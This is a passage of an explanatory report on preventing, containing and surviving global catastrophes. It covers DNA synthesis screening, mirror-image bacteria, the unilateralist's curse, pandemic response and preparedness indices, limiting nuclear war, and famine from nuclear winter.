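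These checks had to work often. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack was under way. Experts disagree about what to infer from such near misses about the chance of war.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories order long stretches of DNA from companies, which make the requested sequence and post it to them. In 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported using this service to rebuild horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, for about $100,000. Smallpox no longer exists outside two high-security laboratories, but controls on samples offer much less protection if someone can order the parts of a virus by post.

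Companies that screen DNA orders use software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert examines any match. They also check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. A vaccine laboratory might receive a sequence that the company would refuse to send to a stranger at a private address.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who have promised to screen orders, are usually said to have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The figure comes from the industry, and nobody has a full count of the companies outside the consortium. It is also a poor guide to the risk from terrorists, who would look for a seller in the other 20 per cent. Benchtop machines that make DNA may let users avoid ordering it altogether.

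A company can also screen badly. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that, with the FBI's knowledge, they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 had sent them. The test involved no usable virus, but it suggests that most companies would have done little to stop a determined buyer.

The law has not filled these gaps. At the start of 2026 neither the United States nor the European Union required every company to screen:

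- In the United States, a White House framework from 2024 told researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen. It did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would make screening compulsory.
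- In the European Union, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening duties. They take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.
- In the United Kingdom, the government published guidance in 2024, which companies may ignore.

A compulsory rule would help honest companies too. Screening costs money, and under a voluntary system a firm that skips it can charge less.

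### Deciding not to build mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror-image bacterium would be built from the opposite forms, but nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that mirror-image bacteria should not be created. Some of them, including Katarzyna Adamala, had worked towards making mirror-image cells. They published their evidence in a technical report of about 300 pages.

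Their main worry is that a mirror-image bacterium might multiply in the body almost unopposed. The immune system recognises germs largely by the shape of their molecules, which would be reversed. To alert many of its defences, it also has to cut up a germ's proteins, and the enzymes that do this work badly on reversed proteins. Animals and plants have similar weaknesses. Outside the body, the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not attack it, and many microbes that eat bacteria would struggle to digest it.

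If this is right, the later layers would offer little protection. Doctors can isolate patients during an epidemic, but they cannot quarantine soil, insects and wild animals. Some drugs might still work, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. Vaccines might fail for the same reason as the body's own defences. A remote island would do little to protect survivors if the bacteria reached it and killed their crops. In the three-layer model, g and e could both be high, so c is the factor to keep low.

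The scientists argued that such a bacterium might still find enough food, even though most of its potential food would have the wrong handedness, because some common nutrients have no handedness. They could not test their whole argument directly without creating the organism, so they relied on experiments with individual mirror-image molecules and on what is known about immunity and ecology. They thought the technology to create it was at least a decade away.

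The group asked funders not to support projects that aim to create a living mirror-image bacterium. It wanted work on single mirror-image proteins to continue. Chemists can already make these proteins, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 scientists discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee made a non-binding recommendation for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Researchers also disagree about how early to stop. Some would forbid making a mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, because it would be a major step towards a living mirror-image cell. Others want to use one to make medicines.

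The danger from mirror-image bacteria was an unseen risk until researchers studied it and warned about it. The warning came while the bacteria were still easy to give up, because no company sold them, no army relied on them, and safer methods could provide most of the expected benefits. A technology with large profits or military uses would be much harder to give up.

### Small yearly risks add up

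A reactor operator or a missile crew that avoids disaster this year has to do so again next year. If q is the chance that prevention fails in any one year, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − q, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is that number multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, the result over a century is:

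1 − 0.999^100 = 0.095

If the chance of a catastrophe starting is one in 1,000 each year, the risk is 9.5 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. To keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent, people would have to hold the yearly chance to about one in 10,000.

The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, and the result changes a great deal if it does not. A modest risk that people keep reducing can be less dangerous in the long run than a smaller one that never falls. Suppose the yearly chance begins at 0.1 per cent and halves every ten years. The first decade adds about 1 per cent to the total risk, the second about half a per cent and the third about a quarter, and the total never exceeds about 2 per cent however long humanity lasts.

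### One dissenter can be enough

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each carry out a dangerous experiment, that the experiment would do more harm than good, and that each laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. In the example, all the laboratories mean well, but the most optimistic one makes the decision. The more laboratories there are, the further its judgement is likely to be from the truth. The horsepox study may be a case of this. Evans and his colleagues saw it as a step towards a better vaccine, while critics thought it made smallpox easier to recreate. Two journals rejected the paper before a third published it.

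Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that people in this position give weight to what the others have decided. If 19 equally well-informed laboratories have declined, the twentieth should suspect its own judgement. The laboratories could also agree to follow a majority vote. But a lone dissenter is sometimes right, and a habit of conformity would hold back useful research as well as dangerous research. The curse can also work in reverse when any one participant can veto a project, because the most pessimistic may block something that would have been good for everyone.

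Voting helps only against dangers that people know about. Before the study of mirror-image bacteria, no funder could have listed making them as a forbidden project. For threats that nobody has thought of, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend regular searches for new dangers, cautious habits in any institution that does risky work, and ways for warnings to reach decision-makers. They add that blaming people for creating risks gives them a reason to be careful but also a reason to hide what they have found.

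### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He suspects this is due more to luck than to caution, since people cannot uninvent a technology.

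His main example is a hypothetical world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion at home with a few ordinary materials, some people among billions would do it, out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort money, and cities could not survive.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, some of them destructive.

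Response could do very little about the home-made bomb, because the city would be destroyed before rescuers heard of the attack, and catching one bomber would not stop the next. This leaves prevention, and Bostrom examines four ways to achieve it: slowing or steering the development of technology, reducing the number of people with bad motives, policing well enough to stop almost any attack in advance, and establishing strong global government. He thinks the first two could help but would rarely be enough. For example, cutting the number of would-be bombers by 99 per cent would still leave some.

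His claim is about devastation, which he sets far below extinction, since the death of 15 per cent of the world's population would count. People in villages and on remote islands might well survive the destruction of the cities in his example, so resilience would still matter. The argument that prevention is the only effective layer against extinction applies better to a threat such as a mirror-image bacterium, which could spread to places no attacker had targeted.

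To show what sufficient policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officials step in when it detects someone preparing an attack. He doesn't advocate building this, and he acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant. The economist Bryan Caplan had already explained in 2008, in Bostrom and Ćirković's volume on global catastrophes, why a tyranny of this kind might last. Past totalitarian states had freer neighbours, whose success undermined them and to which their subjects could flee, but a world government would have no neighbours.

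The case for surveillance therefore depends on how likely it is that some possible invention would by default destroy the civilisation that makes it, and on how likely the people running the system would be to abuse it. Nobody knows either probability. Timing makes the choice harder, because a government that waited for the dangerous invention before building the system might be too late, while one that built it early would hold the power even if the invention never came.

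## Containing a catastrophe before it becomes global

Containing a growing catastrophe depends on responding quickly. In an outbreak, for example, someone has to notice the disease, officials have to decide what to do, and health workers have to carry out the decision. The outbreak grows during all of these steps, so measures that would contain it in the first month may no longer work by the third.

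### What a delay costs

Suppose that cases of a disease double every five days. There are six doublings in 30 days, so a government that acts 30 days earlier faces 64 times fewer cases:

2^(30/5) = 2^6 = 64

Contact tracers might manage to telephone everyone who has met 100 patients. Thirty days later they would have 6,400 patients to deal with.

The delay consists of detection, decision and deployment. If cases double every five days, they grow eightfold in the 15 days doctors take to recognise the disease, twofold in the five days officials take to decide, and fourfold in the ten days health workers need to put the measures in place. In total, cases grow 64-fold. Saving five days at any stage halves the number of cases, so a standing authority to spend emergency money could help as much as a faster laboratory test.

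Slowing the growth helps too. If people avoid crowds so that cases double only every ten days, a 30-day delay multiplies cases by eight. The formula describes only the early part of an epidemic, because growth slows once people become more careful or many are immune.

Officials who decide sooner have less evidence and will sometimes be wrong. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came.

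Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend keeping response teams and equipment ready, with plans that people can carry out at once. They add that the catastrophe must not be able to disable the plan. For example, instructions for a power cut should not exist only on a computer.

Responding quickly helps most against an epidemic, because every patient who isolates slows the spread. It is almost no help after a large asteroid strikes, and in a nuclear war it matters only at the few points where leaders decide whether to continue fighting.

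### SARS and COVID-19

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a disease caused by a coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and reached more than two dozen countries. It killed 774 of about 8,100 known patients. In July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that health workers had contained it. They had no vaccine or proven drug, so they isolated patients and traced and quarantined the people those patients had met.

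COVID-19, caused by a related virus, appeared in late 2019, and the same methods failed to stop it from spreading worldwide. WHO estimates that about 15 million more people than normal died in 2020 and 2021.

The main difference was when patients became infectious. Christophe Fraser and colleagues had explained in 2004 why this matters. According to *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, they identified three important quantities: how many people each patient infects, how quickly one infection leads to the next, and what share of transmission happens before symptoms or without them. Suppose each patient would infect R other people on average without isolation, and a share θ of these infections would happen before symptoms. If doctors isolate every patient perfectly as soon as symptoms begin, each patient infects R × θ people on average, and the outbreak dies out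 if this number is below 1.

Fraser's team estimated θ at under 11 per cent for SARS. For COVID-19, Xi He and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it was about 44 per cent. If R is 3 for both diseases, which is roughly right, the results are:

- SARS: 3 × 0.11 = 0.33
- COVID-19: 3 × 0.44 = 1.32

Isolating everyone as soon as they developed symptoms would have ended SARS but not COVID-19. In practice, isolation is slower and misses people, but SARS could be controlled despite some mistakes. Its patients were most infectious 7 to 10 days after their symptoms began, according to *Asymptomatic and presymptomatic transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, so doctors had about a week to find them.

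To contain COVID-19, tracers had to reach people before they felt ill, which made every delay in testing more harmful. In the model in *Five approaches to the suppression of SARS-CoV-2 without intensive social distancing*, the boundary between suppressing the virus and a large outbreak is sharp, so a slightly slower test can turn suppression into a large outbreak. Restrictions also moved some of the risk into households. *Transmission heterogeneities, kinetics, and controllability of SARS-CoV-2* reports on 1,178 infected people and 15,648 of their contacts in the Chinese province of Hunan. Contacts in the same household faced the highest risk, and that risk rose further under strict distancing.

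Institutions also mattered, but they did not always perform well during the SARS outbreak. China told WHO about it only in February 2003, and officials understated the number of cases in Beijing until April. The world contained SARS despite months of delay, partly through luck. Many countries received infected travellers but few had local outbreaks, and *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* attributes this mainly to the absence of "superspreading" events, in which one patient infects many people, rather than to better preparation.

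A delay of weeks was enough for COVID-19 to escape containment. Doctors in Wuhan had noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia by the end of December 2019, but the Chinese government did not confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January. It closed off the city three days later. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that China would have had 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February if it had acted one week earlier, and 95 per cent fewer if it had acted three weeks earlier.

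Other governments also differed in speed. South Korea, which had changed its laws after a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, approved a commercial test on 4 February 2020. The first test kits the US government sent out were faulty, and most local laboratories could not test for weeks. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, screened travellers early and recorded only seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. But even excellent national responses could not prevent a global pandemic once the virus was spreading freely elsewhere.

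### Did preparedness scores predict the results?

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. It also covers health systems, compliance with international norms and a "risk environment", which includes how effective the government is. It came out in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second, and both later had high death rates.

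If preparation saves lives, the correlation between scores and death rates should be negative, but the first studies found a positive one. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) reported a weak correlation of 0.31 with deaths per million people. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that the correlation across the United Kingdom and the major countries of the European Union was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had vanished by the end of 2020 and was −0.55 by July 2021.

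Reported deaths are also hard to compare between countries, because a country with good laboratories finds more of its cases. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries recorded 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while countries in sub-Saharan Africa recorded 9 per cent of theirs. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

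Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). To adjust for age, they compared each country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the US rate. This adjustment changed the correlation between excess deaths and the Index from 0.11 to −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to do better.

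The 2024 study also analysed the period before vaccines, adjusting for income. A 10 per cent higher score was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections and a 15.7 per cent lower death rate 100 days into a country's outbreak. The differences were smaller after 300 days.

These corrections did not settle the matter. The 2023 result disappeared when the researchers used estimates of excess deaths from WHO or *The Economist*, which depend more on reported COVID-19 deaths. The GHS Index website acknowledges that some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the Index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) had also used IHME data adjusted for under-reporting, for 177 countries up to September 2021. After allowing for age, income and other factors, it found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either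 infection rates or the share of infected people who died.

Trust had a clearer link with infections. Bollyky's team calculated that if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, there might have been 40 per cent fewer infections. The same calculation for trust in government gave 13 per cent. Both figures rest on the assumption that trust caused the difference, which comparing countries cannot establish.

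Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, avoided modelled death counts by studying only 59 countries with complete monthly records of deaths. Countries with higher scores on the Index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly faded when Jang and colleagues looked at advanced and emerging economies separately. They suggest that a high score is mainly a sign of a capable state. Their sample leaves out most poor countries, where the Index might matter more.

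PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand, reports that higher scores predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but not in island countries. An island with a low score could still keep the virus out by closing its borders.

The studies suggest that fewer people died in countries with capable governments and trusting societies, but they don't settle how much formal preparation helped. They tell us little about g, the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, because they compare countries after the virus had spread worldwide. A hospital system that halves a country's deaths might do nothing to stop the next virus from spreading beyond the country where it starts.

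### Looking for new viruses in sewage

Many health authorities test wastewater for known viruses, such as poliovirus and the virus that causes COVID-19. The standard test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material, so it finds only what the laboratory is looking for. Untargeted sequencing instead reads a random sample of all the genetic material in the sewage. Software can search the results for unfamiliar relatives of dangerous viruses, signs of genetic engineering, or any sequence that becomes more common week after week. This could reveal a virus that spreads for months before anyone falls ill.

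A virus is hard to detect in sewage because most of the genetic material there comes from harmless bacteria. Suppose that when one person in 100 is infected, one fragment in ten million comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would find about 100 from the virus. When only one person in 10,000 is infected, it would find about one, which is easy to miss. Earlier detection therefore requires reading far more fragments, and cost limits how many a laboratory can read.

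In 2026 untargeted sequencing is still mostly limited to research and pilot projects. SecureBio, a Massachusetts non-profit, runs one of the best-known projects with partners who collect sewage in US cities. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also collects wastewater from aircraft, which could reveal a virus as it enters the country. Funding is insecure. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the national wastewater programme from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

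Detecting a virus in sewage would also shorten only the first part of the delay. It would not identify any patients, and officials might hesitate to close schools on the evidence of a few fragments of an unknown virus.

### Vaccines within 100 days

In 2021 the British government, which then chaired the G7 group of rich democracies, proposed that the world aim to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, leads the work on vaccines.

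The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, from publication of the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020 to British approval on 2 December. Designing a vaccine was quick. The American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and clinical trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. CEPI therefore wants researchers to do as much as possible in advance, by developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, agreeing on trial plans and keeping factories ready.

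Gregory Barnsley and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2024 that meeting the goal for COVID-19 would have saved about 8.3 million more lives. But a vaccine on this schedule would still come too late to contain an outbreak by itself. If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, and one case becomes about a million. The 100 days also end when a vaccine is ready for approval and large-scale production, before most people have had a dose, so other measures have to slow the virus until then.

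Nobody has yet met the goal for a previously unknown pathogen. Rwanda's response to Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, shows how much preparation can help. The country announced an outbreak on 27 September 2024 and began vaccinating health workers nine days later, using an experimental vaccine that already existed. In August 2025, however, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA is one of the fastest vaccine technologies.

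### The pandemic agreement

WHO's member states adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but it is not yet in force. They left its most disputed part for an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish the annex.

Sharing virus sequences and sharing vaccines both affect how quickly an outbreak can be contained. Laboratories cannot design a test or vaccine without the virus's genetic sequence, and a country has less reason to publish the sequence if it expects richer countries to buy up the vaccine. Rich countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, according to the Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries object that nobody could then hold a company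 to its promise to share the products it makes from them.

A ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments reaffirmed their aim to finish by May 2027. They have planned three more sessions for January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Once the annex is finished, 60 countries must still ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States left WHO in January 2026. The agreement also gives WHO no power to order a lockdown or close a border, so those decisions will remain with national governments.

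### Limiting a nuclear war

Nuclear war is the hardest case for the response layer. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and one launched from a nearby submarine may take half that. Nobody knows whether leaders could stop a nuclear war, because no two countries have fought one against each other. Japan had no nuclear weapons when the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945.

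People who think a nuclear war could remain limited point out that both governments would have an overwhelming reason to stop. A country with missiles hidden on submarines also would not have to retaliate immediately, because it could still do so later. Since 1974 US planners have prepared small strikes so that a president would have options between doing nothing and launching an all-out attack. Nuclear powers have also kept conventional fighting within limits, as China and the Soviet Union did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999 and 2025. But none of those governments had crossed the clearest limit, the one against using nuclear weapons.

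The economist Thomas Schelling thought the limit of using no nuclear weapons at all was special because both sides can recognise it without negotiating. Once someone has crossed it, there is no equally obvious place to stop. If one side fires only three weapons to show restraint, the other may think a larger attack has begun.

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, raised a more practical objection in 1981. He argued that control would become very difficult after several tens of strategic weapons had exploded, even if neither side deliberately attacked the other's command systems. Leaders might want to stop but be unable to reach their own forces or each other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in 2018 that satellites make this worse because some serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attack on one during a conventional war could look like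 preparation for a nuclear strike.

Containing a nuclear war therefore depends heavily on whether leaders still have reliable information and a way to talk after the first explosions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. Protecting command posts well, adding backup communications and abandoning plans to launch on warning would give leaders more time. A promise not to attack the enemy's leaders would leave someone able to order a ceasefire, though military planners may see those leaders as the most valuable target.

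The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads. A war that stopped after 20 had been used could kill millions of people, but it would do far less harm to the world's food supply than one that used thousands. This difference makes hotlines and backup communications worth having even if they would probably fail. It does not justify a low estimate of g, because experience has not shown Schelling's and Ball's objections to be wrong.

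### Keeping unused capacity ready

Response teams and stockpiles may sit unused for decades. Equipment wears out, staff leave, and a politician who cuts the budget will probably see no harm before the next election. During a bird flu scare in 2006, for example, California began spending more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million protective masks. It stopped paying for their upkeep in 2011 to save about $6 million a year. When COVID-19 arrived, the mobile hospitals were gone and most of the masks had expired.

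One remedy is to use emergency capacity for ordinary work. A laboratory that tests for influenza every winter keeps its staff and supply chains, and hospitals can use stockpiled masks before they expire and replace them with new ones. This works less well for equipment with no everyday use. Regular exercises can maintain some skills between emergencies.

Governments can also pay companies to keep factories available. In 2023 the European Commission signed contracts that reserve enough capacity to make 325 million vaccine doses a year in an emergency, at a cost of up to €160 million a year. Such contracts do not guarantee that a company will run its factory competently. The US government had a similar arrangement with Emergent BioSolutions from 2012, and in early 2021 a mix-up of ingredients at the company's Baltimore plant spoiled about 15 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine.

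Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency gets most of its income from a levy on energy, so it does not have to compete for funds in every annual budget. When COVID-19 arrived, the agency had masks to send to hospitals. Many were past their expiry date, but the agency judged that they still worked.

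## Surviving and recovering from a global catastrophe

When prevention and response have both failed, extinction depends on who is still alive, what they can eat and whether their descendants last. The argument that a global catastrophe would probably leave survivors who recover has five premises, most of which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues state briefly:

1. People live on almost all of the Earth's land, so a catastrophe is likely to miss some of them.
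2. Some people have little or no contact with the rest of the world.
3. Stores of food and other supplies would carry survivors through the worst period.
4. A small group can stay alive and raise enough children to replace itself.
5. Its descendants can eventually rebuild a society able to deal with later dangers.

How well each premise holds depends on the threat. Dispersal protects people from threats that do their damage in particular places. It helps in a nuclear winter because the cold would be worst in the far north and milder in the tropics and the southern oceans. It helps less in a pandemic, since travellers carry the disease with them. Disease can destroy a whole species. The native rats of Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, died out around 1900 after ships brought black rats carrying a parasite, though the native rats lived only on that one small island.

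Isolation is the better defence against a pandemic. In 1918 American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. But isolation is rarely complete. COVID-19 reached a Chilean base in Antarctica in December 2020. The campaign group Survival International counts 196 peoples who avoid contact with outsiders, and a single visitor could infect any of them. In a nuclear winter, isolation could be a handicap, because an Antarctic station grows almost none of its own food.

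The world's cereal stocks would last about four months at the normal rate of use. If a pandemic killed 99 per cent of people and left the warehouses intact, the same grain would be enough to feed the survivors for more than 30 years, although it would spoil long before then. In a nuclear winter, most people would still be alive when the harvests failed, so the grain would last only months.

A hostile agent, such as a group or machine trying to kill everyone, undermines all five premises. It can search remote places, burn stores and attack wherever it sees signs of rebuilding. Distance and concealment would delay it, but people would survive only if it were also weak, careless or short-lived.

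### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear explosions in cities can start huge fires. If smoke from them reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, rain doesn't wash it out. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that the smoke can then stay up for years, spread round the globe and cool the surface by blocking sunlight.

In a 2022 *Nature Food* paper, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the resulting famine. They ran a climate model with six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes. They used the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight to model harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes in the sea to model fish catches. From these they estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. Four of the six cases were as follows.

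| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three cases represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In the largest war, the average temperature over farmland would drop by up to 14.8°C, and the calories from crops would fall by about 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

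The last column assumes that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain normally fed to animals goes to people. It also assumes that each country gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. A country that could meet 40 per cent of its food needs would therefore save 40 per cent of its people. If it shared the food equally, many more might starve.

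Xia's team left out many things that could change the result. Farmers might plant hardier crops or build greenhouses, but they might also have no fuel or fertiliser, and damage to the ozone layer would let in more ultraviolet light. The size of the largest war is also uncertain. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review requested by the US Congress, uses 2,000 warheads in the largest scenario it recommends to modellers, and considers it more likely that a country would use about half its arsenal than all of it.

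Even the worst case is far from extinction, with enough food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the study, which used the 2010 population. Australia does unusually well because it grows a lot of wheat, and wheat holds up there in the model. For this famine to lead to extinction, something else, such as a war over the remaining farmland followed by a pandemic, would have to kill the people in the places that could still grow food.

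### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Most researchers accept that a large mass of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth, but they disagree about whether burning cities would put it there. A firestorm, in which many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, can drive smoke very high. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima caused a firestorm, but the bombing of Nagasaki did not.

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons. They found that only about 0.2 million tonnes of soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long, whereas Robock's group had assumed 5 million. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the two groups' opposite conclusions to this disagreement about the fires and their soot.

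Robock objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little fuel and too much wind, and for only 40 minutes. They had also left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into cloud, which pushes a plume higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team ran further simulations with more fuel and said the wind had been gentle enough for a firestorm. They argued that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would come early in the fire, and that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because they contain so much concrete. They conceded that the missing heat needed more research.

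That concession has become more important since 2022, when Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that moisture greatly affects how high a firestorm's smoke rises and advised against using dry simulations for this purpose. Their result weakens the Los Alamos case if firestorms form, but it does not show that they would form. A contributor to *A non alarmist model of nuclear winter* points out that the Los Alamos study also offers little evidence about a war between Russia and the United States, because it covered only weapons with the yields of simple fission bombs.

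Wildfires offer some real-world evidence about how smoke from burning cities might behave. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 absorbed sunlight, warmed and rose high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and forests burn differently from concrete cities.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that university scientists have generally found a severe risk, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally played it down. He criticises the laboratories, which he thinks benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy. Their interests are a good reason to have their work checked independently, but are not evidence about whether concrete buildings burn well enough to create a firestorm.

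The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and declined to estimate how much any particular war would cool the Earth. It found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people and ecosystems would react. Estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war are similarly uncertain, ranging from none to everyone on Earth, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). This is the announcement of a Stanford lecture by Brian Toon, who worked with Xia and is on the other side of the dispute. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

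Some newer studies do not bear on the dispute. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) reports on a model of such a conflict by Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues at the University of Exeter. They found that the northern hemisphere would cool by about 1°C in the first year, with falls of up to 5°C in Russia, and that the disruption would last about six years. But they started from 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, the quantity that Los Alamos disputes.

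### Food that needs little sunlight

Researchers who study famine after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact use the term "resilient foods" for foods that people could still produce in the dark and cold. Many of these researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that David Denkenberger helped to found and that campaigns for preparation. The main candidates are:

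- crops that tolerate cool weather, planted nearer the equator
- seaweed, which grows quickly in dim light
- sugar made from wood and other plant fibre
- protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas
- vegetables in simple greenhouses.

Morgan Rivers and colleagues combined these foods in one model in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (2024). With no trade and no adaptation, there was a global famine. When countries scaled up resilient foods quickly, many avoided famine. When they also kept trading, there was enough food for everyone. Rivers and colleagues warn that poor preparation, fighting or economic collapse would make this harder.

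Moving crops is probably the simplest measure, since farmers already know how to grow wheat and potatoes. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that planting different crops in different places could roughly double the world's food production in the worst years. That could save billions of people, but it would not be enough alone, because if the harvest had fallen to a tenth of normal, doubling it would only bring it to a fifth.

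Blouin, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter*, grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature expected in a nuclear winter. Until recently nobody had tested such crops under these conditions. All three gave usable yields in the conditions forecast for the tropics, but in those forecast for temperate countries the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The crop models behind current estimates do not account for this collapse. The tropical yields may also be optimistic, because the chambers had no pests, storms or fertiliser shortages.

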